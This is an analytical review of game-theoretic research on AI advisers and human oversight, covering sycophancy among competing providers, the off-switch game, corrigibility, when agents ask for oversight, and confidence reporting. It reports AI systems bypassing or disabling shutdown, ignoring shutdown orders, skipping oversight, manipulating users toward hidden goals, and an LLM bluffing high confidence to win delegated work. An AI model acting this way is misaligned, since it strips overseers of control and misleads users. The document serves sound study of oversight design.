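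Users may also reward the same bias in every provider. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging AI systems and pick one, much as the user picks one provider in the game. The agreeable system was chosen by 54.6 percent. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice. If feeling understood is part of what people want, which it may be, the choice is not a mistake. But if they want good decisions and choose by how the conversation feels, providers compete to make conversations feel good rather than to improve decisions.

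El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour increased in nine cases out of ten. After training, one model won 56 percent of sales contests against the untrained version, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, a small increase in absolute terms. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, whereas the user in the theorem knows how each provider's messages relate to the truth.

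### One model for many users

A provider that serves everyone with the same model can have a reason to keep all its users uninformed. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely states. A user earns 1 for the right action, 0 for the wrong one and 2/3 for playing safe. Her only provider wants her to be right, so it tells her the state. If the provider must use the same model for a second user, whom it strongly wants to play safe, it does better to tell neither user anything, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. The same outcome can be an equilibrium with two competing providers. If providers can tailor their models to each user, they compete for each user separately and the original guarantee holds again.

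But tailoring also carries a danger. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 argues more persuasively when it has personal information about its opponent.

### Users who can be manipulated

The proof relies on the user being able to ignore everyone except the honest provider. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI adviser, and advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 percent of the time. When a second model watched the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4 percent. The warnings also reduced honest advisers' success by 8.6 percentage points. Testing the providers first may not protect people either. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes work by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option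 five- to eightfold, yet people still rated them as helpful.

To account for this in the proof, suppose that after one provider switches to the ideal conversation, its rivals still override it in a share m of decisions. The switch is then worth at most m less to any provider, so the guarantee drops to V − 2ε − m. At the rate in the experiment with warnings, the user could lose another 0.30 of the payoff range. That rate probably overstates m, because some participants might have chosen the adviser's preferred option anyway. But m may also grow as models improve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans across 18,978 conversations, even though the humans had strong incentives to win.

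### Errors that do not follow payoffs

The averaging argument requires the user to react in nearly the same way whichever provider informs her. It doesn't require serious mistakes to be rare, as quantal response does. For example, a doctor who learns the best drug but writes a random prescription 5 percent of the time meets the condition. With competing providers, her payoff is still within 2ε of what she would get if she had an ideal adviser and made the same errors. The errors lower her payoff by at most another 0.05.

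A doctor who always underrates one drug because of an old scare can also meet the condition, but the guarantee is then less useful because it compares her with an equally biased doctor who has an honest adviser, and both may do badly.

The condition fails when the user's errors depend on who is speaking. Suppose the doctor ignores the third company's system, as many players in the bargaining experiment ignored their AI adviser. That company could switch to the ideal conversation without affecting what she does, so its inequality drops out of the average. The best remaining average weights the other two companies equally, and it favours their drugs over the third company's by 0.15. Even if she judges everything else she hears perfectly, ε rises from zero to 0.075, which weakens the guarantee by 0.15.

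## The off-switch game with a human who makes mistakes

Someone who consults several AI advisers has to find the best option, while a human overseer may only need to stop a bad one. She can do that only if the AI system lets her. A system with almost any goal has some reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot may still prefer to keep its off switch working if it is unsure what the human wants.

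The robot in their game is considering one action. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to her, and being off is worth 0. The robot aims only to maximize her payoff, but it doesn't know U. She knows U but cannot write down her preferences for the robot in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her to a company and the robot to its employee, so she is the principal and the robot is her agent. But when the robot defers, she is also an intermediary, because she decides whether the proposed action goes ahead.

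### Why deferring to a rational human never loses

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once earns 4 on average. A rational human stops the action exactly when it is bad, so deferring earns 8 on average.

To generalise this, let π(U) be the probability that she lets through an action worth U. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the average payoff from deferring minus the average payoff from the better of the other two choices:

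Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs about U. With a rational human, deferring pays U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average deferring does at least as well as acting and at least as well as switching off. Δ therefore cannot be negative. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, Δ is above zero, because acting and switching off each have some chance of being the wrong choice.

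The proof holds even for a robot that is almost certain the action is good, though the incentive to defer may then be tiny. If the chance of −20 is one in a thousand, deferring is worth just 0.02 points more than acting.

Her decision is useful to the robot because it depends on U. If lightning triggered the switch at random, waiting would give a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and from being off, which can't exceed the higher one. A robot that already knows U also gains nothing by deferring, and it loses if she might misjudge the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

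### The incentive to defer to a noisy human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider a human who chooses by the logit formula, so that π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−λU)) and costly mistakes are rare. They assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

The first term measures what the robot can learn from her decision. The variance σ² is the robot's uncertainty about U. The slope π′(U) shows how much more likely she is to let the action through if it becomes slightly more valuable. The slope is zero if she decides at random, and negative if she is more likely to stop better actions.

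The second term is the expected loss from her overrides if they were random. C is the event that she overrides the choice the robot would have made alone, either by stopping an action it expected to be good or by allowing one it expected to be bad. Each random override would lose |μ| on average, the amount by which the robot expected its preferred choice to be better.

The formula holds because E[U·π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)] when U is normally distributed. If μ is positive, the robot would earn μ by acting alone. Subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human stops the action. If μ is negative, the robot would switch itself off and earn 0, so the expression stays as it is, and E[π(U)] is the probability that the human overrides the robot by allowing the action.

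The next table applies the formula to the normal belief from the example above, which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12.

| Human | Value of her information | Cost of random overrides | Incentive to defer, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.74 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| λ = 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |

The noisiest human overrides the robot only a little more often than the rational one, 45 percent of the time compared with 37 percent. But her decisions are much less informative, so the robot does better by acting alone.

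A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making the robot more uncertain. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Stopping good actions and missing bad ones

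Under the logit model, the human is as likely to wrongly reject a good action as to wrongly allow an equally bad one, but real overseers may make one of these errors more often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and separate error rates for good and bad actions. It represents a human who errs as a rational player whose payoffs are sometimes reversed. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case.

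In the example, let g be the probability that she wrongly stops a good action, and b the probability that she fails to stop a bad one. Deferring earns 8(1 − g) − 4b on average, and acting alone earns 4. The robot therefore defers as long as

2g + b < 1.

Wrongly stopping good actions counts twice as much as wrongly allowing bad ones, because good actions add 8 points to the average and bad ones subtract only 4. How much error the robot tolerates therefore depends heavily on which of these mistakes the human makes.

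| Her errors | Robot defers while her error rate is below | Chance of harm just below that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common for good and bad actions | 33% | 6.7% |
| Only stops good actions | 50% | 0% |
| Only misses bad actions | 100% | 20% |

In the last case, the robot never strictly prefers to act alone. At worst, the human misses every bad action and lets everything through, so deferring has the same result as acting at once.

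The margin test would guarantee deference only up to an error rate of about 12 percent, because it allows for errors that lose the full payoff range of 30 points. Here an error loses 8 points on average compared with acting alone. A logit human also does better than the one-third limit implies, because her worst errors are rarer. The robot defers to her as long as λ is above about 0.053. At that threshold, she stops 37 percent of good actions but allows only 26 percent of bad ones.

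When the two error rates are equal, the limit is the smaller of the two contributions divided by their sum, here 4/12. It never exceeds one half, and it falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the chance of −20 were 2 percent instead of 20 percent, the robot would defer only to a human who erred less than 3.9 percent of the time.

The effects of the two errors swap if the robot expects the action to be bad. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20. Acting without asking the human loses 5 on average, so if the robot could not ask, it would switch itself off. Wrongly stopping good actions alone never makes switching off better than asking her, because the robot would not have taken those actions anyway. But if she lets through more than half of the bad actions, the robot does better to switch itself off than to ask her.

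### Deferring without preventing harm

An incentive guarantee ensures that the robot always has a reason to defer, but it may do little to prevent harm. In the original example, suppose the human misses nine in ten bad actions and never stops a good one. The robot defers and earns 4.4, slightly more than it would alone, but harm occurs 18 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without any oversight. An outcome guarantee that harm occurs at most 1 percent of the time would require her to miss no more than one in 20 bad actions, however willing the robot is to defer.

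A human who is too cautious causes the opposite problem. Suppose she stops every bad action but also 55 percent of good ones. Deferring then earns 3.6, so the robot acts alone, and the chance of harm rises from 0 to 20 percent. The robot's choice is correct by her own payoffs. But if the harm is actually worse than −20, her caution has led the robot to bypass her where she was most useful.

A designer can avoid this by making deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a robot separate scores for deferring, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It weights these scores so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the one-round game, the robot then waits for the human no matter how often she errs.

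This gives the robot an incentive to defer but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the example, if the human makes the wrong decision more than two-thirds of the time in both cases, deferring earns less than 0 on average, and Nayebi's robot would still defer. Nayebi proves more generally that a robot can respect human control and do harm on average, or ignore it and do good on average.

Nayebi adds two conditions to guarantee that the average payoff is not negative. Being off must not be harmful on average, and the human must always stop an action that she expects to be worse than being off. In the example, the second condition makes b zero, so deferring earns 8(1 − g), which is never negative. The guarantee therefore holds however many good actions she stops, although stopping them may make the robot useless.

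A robot that always defers to humans would also let a toddler switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirement to accept shutdown depend on the circumstances, since a designer may want different behaviour in different situations.

### A robot that learns from the human's choices

In the original game, the robot's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where that belief comes from. The human first sends the robot a message consisting of her past choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she preferred. The robot estimates her preferences from these choices and decides whether to try a new recipe, ask her first or stay with the familiar one.

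The human's choices are noisy because she can't reliably tell apart two options of similar value. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that knows her preferences exactly should never defer to her. A robot that is uncertain about her preferences should defer when her judgment is likely to add enough information to outweigh her mistakes, as in the original game.

Asking her may also take time or effort, which weakens the incentive further. A robot that is certain of her preferences should not ask a perfectly rational human if asking takes even a little time or effort. In the +10 and −20 example, an uncertain robot should ask a rational human if the time and effort amount to a loss of less than 4 points. If she errs 20 percent of the time in both directions, the limit drops to 1.6 points.

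Another version replaces the random noise with a fixed threshold. If the two options differ by less than this threshold, the human cannot tell them apart and says that either will do. Deferring then has a range of possible payoffs, minus a small penalty for her imprecision. A robot that judges this range by its worst value defers less readily than one that judges it by its best. If the robot already knows her preferences, it loses by deferring only when the difference between the options is below the threshold.

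Some options may be impossible to rank, for instance when one recipe tastes better and the other is healthier. If the robot is uncertain and the human is rational, no alternative to deferring is better on every count, which is a weaker result than showing that deferring is best. Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to defer more often in this setting, because several sets of preferences are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove it.

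Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom sent the robot 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and they made similar decisions even though their methods differed in accuracy. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that ignore uncertainty, because a robot built on one may disable its off switch. But they count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch, including decisions to do nothing, which overstates the danger. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates doing nothing from disabling the switch by adding a shutdown command that the robot can block or bring about itself.

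### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the games so far, the robot has bypassed the human only because she might make a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can also have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human if the robot and the human each have private information.

In one example, a robot is about to run code that deletes files on a computer. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the robot knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations of operating system version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

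| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always defers to the human. On version 1.0, running the code loses 1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it gains 2 on average, so she allows it. The overall average is 1.

The robot can do better by running legacy code at once and deferring only when the code is modern. When it defers, the human still stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because the pair no longer misses the gain from legacy code on version 1.0. Deferring now also signals that the code is modern.

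Garber and colleagues found cases where the robot defers less to a better-informed human. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always defers if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the robot to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less. In other games, letting the robot send one more kind of message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

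These results do not require the human to infer anything from the robot's decision to defer. If she makes no such inference, giving her more information can still make the robot defer less, and it can even lower the average payoff.

The conflict disappears if the robot can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, she would then run legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0. The robot could always defer, and the average payoff would be 2, higher than under either earlier plan. But she would have to understand what the robot reports, which may be unrealistic when the robot knows far more than she does. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like theirs arise in practice.

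### When the robot misjudges the human

An uncertain robot needs some model of how the human makes mistakes, and that model may be wrong. The table uses the +10 and −20 example again, with the same error rate for good and bad actions.

| Robot's estimate of her error rate | True error rate | Robot's choice | Average payoff | Payoff from the other choice | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
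| 10% | 45% | Defers | 2.6 | 4.0 | 9% |
| 40% | 5% | Acts alone | 4.0 | 7.4 | 20% |

If the robot trusts her too much, it loses 1.4 points, but harm is still less likely than if it had acted alone. Trusting her too little loses 3.4 points and raises the chance of harm from 1 to 20 percent. A designer who mainly wants to prevent harm should therefore make the robot overestimate her reliability when it would otherwise act. The same bias is dangerous when the robot would otherwise switch itself off, because deferring then lets her approve something harmful.

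In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. The best robot always obeys a perfectly rational human, but it sometimes disobeys one who is not perfectly rational, and she is better off as a result.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot choosing the preferences that best explain the human's orders takes the same actions whatever value it assumes for λ, her precision. A wrong value scales all its estimates by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A wrong value can change what the theoretically best robot does, because that robot also uses prior beliefs about her preferences, and λ determines how much weight her orders get relative to those beliefs. The result for the first robot applies only if her errors follow the logit model. If she has a systematic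 bias, no value of λ describes her correctly.

A worse problem arises when the robot's model omits something the human cares about. The robot then disobeys too often, and she may be better off with one that always obeys. A model that includes irrelevant considerations is safer, because it makes the robot more obedient, and the robot still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how well its model explains them. If the model explains them poorly, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this improved the results when the model was missing something and did no lasting damage when it wasn't.

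*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass this test and still choose the wrong action afterwards. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a robot learns what a human values from her behaviour. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one. The human always orders the better action, and the robot's model seems to predict her perfectly. When the trial ends, the robot chooses what it takes to be the same action and performs the worse one every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot ignores her shutdown orders permanently.

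Carey's main objection concerns errors in the robot's idea of what the human values, rather than in its model of her mistakes. In one example, a programming error has a 10 percent chance of reversing a sign in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, the robot expects a large gain from an action that would lose the human 50 points. Because it is certain about the sign, it takes the action even if she orders it to shut down. She therefore has a 5 percent chance of losing 50 points, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 points she can gain at best.

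Programming the robot to obey every shutdown command makes a positive average payoff possible again, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can also backfire, because even a robot without the error may then shut down just to get the reward. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module.

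The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being about whether this conditional obedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. Freedman and Gleave argue in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, that human errors become more likely as the robot's plans get longer, which weakens its incentive to defer. Asking the human to approve only small steps would help but take far more of her time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a longer game in which an AI system repeatedly chooses whether to ask the human.

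One reader of the post replied that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the robot knows exactly how the human errs. This is reasonable if only her average payoff matters, but she can still lose control. If the robot correctly estimates that she errs 40 percent of the time, it acts alone and earns 4 instead of 3.2, while the chance of harm rises from 8 to 20 percent. The reader also doubted that small steps are safe to approve, since a person shown individual bits of data sent over the internet couldn't judge their effects. A respondent in the same discussion accepted that models of human error will always be imperfect and favoured methods that tolerate this.

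Nayebi's robot is one such method, because it defers without estimating how reliable the human is. It does not fully answer Carey, however, because its scores may come from machine learning and so may contain errors. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in those scores and in the robot's planning. This limit is low when the errors are small, but a reversed sign in the score for deference would be a very large error.

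## When an AI system must choose whether to ask for oversight

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes one action and the human is always there to consider it, but an AI agent working through a long task may take hundreds of actions, too many for anyone to consider. *The Oversight Game*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati released in October 2025 and later revised, models this problem as a game in which the AI must learn when to ask for help and the human must learn when to check.

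### Two choices at every step

Overman and Bayati take an AI system that has already been trained and, without changing it, add two choices at each step. The AI proposes an action, then either plays, which means carrying out that action, or asks for oversight. At the same moment, the human chooses to trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. In the other three cases the proposed action goes ahead, so she cannot stop an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent systems so autonomous that forcing an intervention would be too expensive or impossible.

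In the main version, the AI and the human share one payoff. It falls by a large amount for every unsafe action and by a small amount whenever the AI asks or the human oversees. The table uses the numbers from the paper's first experiment, for a step where the proposed action is certain to be unsafe and the human's correction is certain to be safe.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
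| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is clearly for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but it is also an equilibrium for the AI to play and the human to trust. If the human is going to trust, asking only wastes 0.1 points, and if the AI is going to play, overseeing wastes the same amount. A little error helps the players leave this worse equilibrium. The human does better to oversee once the AI has more than a 0.2 percent chance of asking by accident, and the AI does better to ask once the human has more than that chance of overseeing by accident.

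### Three theorems and their assumptions

In a Markov game, the players move through a series of states, and their choices in each state affect their payoffs and the next state. It is a Markov potential game if a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's long-run payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A game with one shared payoff is the simplest case, because the payoff is itself the potential. Players who each keep improving their own strategy in such a game will approach a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

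The first theorem, on autonomy, covers cases where the AI switches from asking to playing in some state while the human's strategy stays the same. If the switch leaves the AI no worse off, the human is no worse off either. The AI's gain equals the change in the potential. The human's payoff changes by that amount plus the change in a private term, which the theorem assumes never falls when the AI asks less. The result therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it is immediate if the payoff is shared. The paper also covers payoffs that differ by private amounts of up to κ per step. The human can then lose up to 4κ/(1−γ), where γ is the weight that a payoff keeps for each step it lies in the future. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that is 200 points, as much as four unsafe actions.

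The second theorem guarantees a safe equilibrium with the least possible oversight when the players share a payoff and at least one pair of strategies never leads to an unsafe action. This equilibrium is a safe pair with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing. Neither player can lower that cost alone without making an unsafe action possible.

The third theorem limits what safety costs in task performance. Suppose every correction is safe and lowers the expected long-run value of the original task by at most ε. Compared with the unsupervised system, the total loss is then at most

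ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ),

or 100ε when γ is 0.99. If the human shuts the system down instead of correcting it, the limit applies only when stopping is nearly as good for the task as carrying on.

### Learning when to ask

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a system to cross a 10-by-12 board by the quickest route, and then put lava in three places on that route. The simulated human can see which moves lead into lava but doesn't know where the goal is. When she corrects the system, she picks at random among the safe moves.

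Each player learned its own strategy separately. The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15 percent to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds, while the rate of intervention fell from about 50 to 28.2 percent. In another version, the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the AI's penalty for asking. The AI then asked at about 40 percent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 percent, again with no unsafe actions.

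The system also reached its goal, which the third theorem does not guarantee. A random step away from the goal loses at least about 0.2 points, so the theorem allows a total loss of 20, and reaching the goal is worth only 10.

The second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with gaps in the instructions. In one, a user wants party guests to have access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. After training, the copy playing the AI asked for oversight at an average of 99.4 percent of risky steps over ten runs, and the copy playing the human oversaw at 99.8 percent. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 percent.

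If the lapses are independent, about 1.6 percent of tasks with two risky steps still contain one that nobody checks, and an unchecked risky step causes harm at least 70 percent of the time. Training also began from favorable conditions, because the prompts told both models to be careful with risky or ambiguous actions, and the models already asked or oversaw at about 85 percent of risky steps. Without such prompts, AI agents may ask far less. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that most leading agents failed by confidently acting on wrong beliefs without asking anyone. Training a model with 32 billion parameters improved both its questions and its completed work, so this failing can be corrected.

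### Corrections that cause harm

The human on the lava board does not need to know the goal because she always identifies lava correctly. The tool-use experiment similarly assumes that any risky step becomes safe once the AI asks for oversight and the other model oversees. Neither experiment therefore tests how well a person corrects an AI system.

Suppose instead that a correction at a dangerous step is itself unsafe with probability e. Asking and overseeing is then worth −0.2 − 50e in the table above, which is better than −50 as long as e is below 99.6 percent. The players should therefore keep asking even an almost useless overseer. In the smart lock task, where playing is less certain to cause harm, asking about the guest list stays worthwhile until about 65 percent of corrections are unsafe.

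The incentive to ask is therefore very robust, but any e above zero causes some harm. On a route with three dangerous steps, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 1 − (1−e)³.

| Corrections that are unsafe | Chance of harm over three corrections |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 49% |

To keep the chance of harm below 1 percent, the human must get no more than one correction in 300 wrong. She may also trust the AI when she should oversee it, which lets the action through, just as when an inspector misses a violation.

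The first of the three theorems holds for any value of e, provided that the shared payoff counts the harm. If the human's corrections are worse than the AI's own actions, both players are better off when the AI stops asking. The second theorem can fail at any e above zero. If every route needs a correction at a dangerous step, no pair of strategies is perfectly safe, so the theorem has nothing to apply to. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because it affects how often the players ask and not how well she corrects. Asking earlier may help if there is a point at which none of the available moves is dangerous. Shutting the system down may also help if being off is harmless.

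The limit in the third theorem still holds for an unsafe correction that loses at most ε on the original task. But the original task on the board was to reach the goal quickly, regardless of lava.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much a single correction achieves. AI supervisors watched recordings of smaller AI agents doing back-office work such as refunds and stock corrections. A supervisor could replace one irreversible action per recording before it was carried out, and the agent then continued by itself. Five supervisors saw 62 recordings that were heading for failure and intervened in almost all of them. Their corrections raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points compared with letting the agent repeat its own action. They also intervened in 1 to 8 of 25 recordings that were heading for success, with almost no effect on the result.

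Most failed corrections left an already failing task unfixed, which is less serious than causing new harm, but some made things worse. In a related test, models saw the whole failed recording before proposing a correction. One model changed a refund of €2.66 to €12.26, and the agent's success rate from that point fell from three attempts in five to none. One supervisor's corrections gained 45 points when made with the knowledge that the task had failed, compared with 31 when made live.

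These supervisors were AI models, and people may do better or worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues from decades of research on automation that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. If so, e would rise during use, so a test before deployment would underestimate it.

A weaker guarantee is possible without a perfect overseer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations can do nearly as well as the mentor would, while needing less help over time. The agent's guaranteed performance therefore depends on how good the mentor is.

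### A warning the operator would ignore

Both players in the Oversight Game know how dangerous each state is. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) instead gives each player private information. For example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the rack is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. The robot doesn't know how much the operator values each outcome, but she does.

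| What the operator sees | Value to her | Chance if the rack is sound | Chance if it is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0 | 70% |
| Item drops | −700 | 0 | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0 |
| Pick 30 percent faster | +500 | 80% | 0 |

The grasp is worth +430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is damaged. Stopping the robot is worth 0. The operator thinks that there is a 30 percent chance of damage, so she expects

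0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

and would let the grasp go ahead. Suppose that the rack is in fact damaged and the robot has detected it. If she treats a request for oversight as a routine interruption, she still expects +49 and still trusts the robot. A request costs the team 100 points and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and on average the team loses 840.

Neither player can fix this alone. As long as she ignores requests, the robot's silence saves both of them 100 points, so it is the kind of autonomy that is acceptable under the first theorem. Selten's trembles don't remove the problem either. If the robot sometimes asks by accident, equally often whatever the state of the rack, she still learns nothing from a request.

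Now suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when the rack is damaged. She can then infer from a request that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. Her average rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271, a gain of 222. But the robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she has the values in the table. If she does not, she would want the grasp to go ahead even with a damaged rack, and requests would waste 30 points on average. The expected gain for the team is (222 − 30)/2 = 96.

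With this understanding, asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 12 percent chance (100/840) that she has those values. Her estimate of the danger no longer matters. Without the understanding, she steps in only if she thinks damage is more than 34 percent likely (430/1,270), so an estimate of 30 percent is slightly too low.

Tong assumes that requests are either perfectly reliable or meaningless. The next table shows a new calculation that uses the same payoffs but introduces one kind of error at a time.

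| Error | Team's gain at an error rate of 10% | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails to ask about a damaged rack | 86 | 100% |
| Operator ignores a genuine warning | 83 | 76% |
| Robot asks about a sound rack | 74 | 44% |

False alarms do the most damage because sound racks are more common and a false alarm often stops a grasp worth 430. The operator keeps obeying the robot's requests long after false alarms have become a burden. She has reason to ignore requests only when the robot asks about more than 84 percent of sound racks.

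### How a request acquires its meaning

Tong describes two ways repeated play can help, in a model where the robot's proposals stay hazardous from round to round. In the first, the operator learns from what happens. In the warehouse, one hazardous grasp is enough to make her respond to requests from then on. If the stack topples or the item drops, she knows something is wrong, and even a normal pick raises her estimate of the danger from 30 to 46 percent. But learning this way loses 840 points on average.

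Subtler faults take longer to learn about. Suppose that a hazardous robot fails in 20 percent of grasps and a sound one in 10 percent. The operator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the robot is hazardous, and she steps in when her estimate rises above 34 percent. Tong's formula gives an average of between 34 and 50 grasps before she steps in.

The second way is for the robot to ask whenever its proposal is hazardous, even though she is slow to react. She lets the first grasp go ahead, but draws the right conclusion from the request and stops the later grasps. The first request lowers the robot's payoff a round before it has any effect, so the robot needs to be slightly more confident that she cares. The threshold is 12 percent divided by γ.

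That result compares asking with having an operator who never learns from accidents, which makes asking look better. Tong leaves open whether asking is better than letting her learn. The result also assumes that she already knows the robot's rule but applies it one round late. An operator who doesn't know the rule would have to learn what requests mean. She could do this without an accident, for example by having someone inspect the rack after each of the first few requests.

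### An agent that is paid when it is trusted

The robot wants what is best for the team, so it has no reason to hide a damaged rack. A commercial AI agent, however, may earn money only when someone gives it work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies such an agent over two rounds. The agent knows whether its chance of completing a task is 85 or 15 percent, and reports one of these numbers to a user. She can delegate the task for a fee of 0.10, or do it herself with effort equivalent to a fee of 0.50. A completed task is worth 1, so she should delegate when the agent is more than 60 percent likely to succeed. She sees the agent's result only if she delegates.

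Some agents in the model always tell the truth, but honest reporting by the others is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. An agent facing a hard task could then claim 85 percent, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

How much the agent bluffs depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it always claims high confidence. If one failure would end the user's trust but a success would preserve it, the agent always bluffs when it puts more than 46 percent of the weight on the current fee, and otherwise bluffs some of the time. In other equilibria, the agent understates its chances on easy tasks, but these exist only if the user thinks fewer than half of all agents are honest.

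Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model, gpt-oss-120b, and told it the true probabilities of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 percent of those it would probably complete. The prompt told the model to act as a strategic agent and maximise its payoff, so these figures show how it responds to the incentive, not how often it would mislead users unprompted. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the same incentive raised its overconfidence from 10 to 19 percentage points and halved the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers.

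In the first test, a user who took the agent's reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew how the agent reports, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because most of the loss comes from information missing from the reports.

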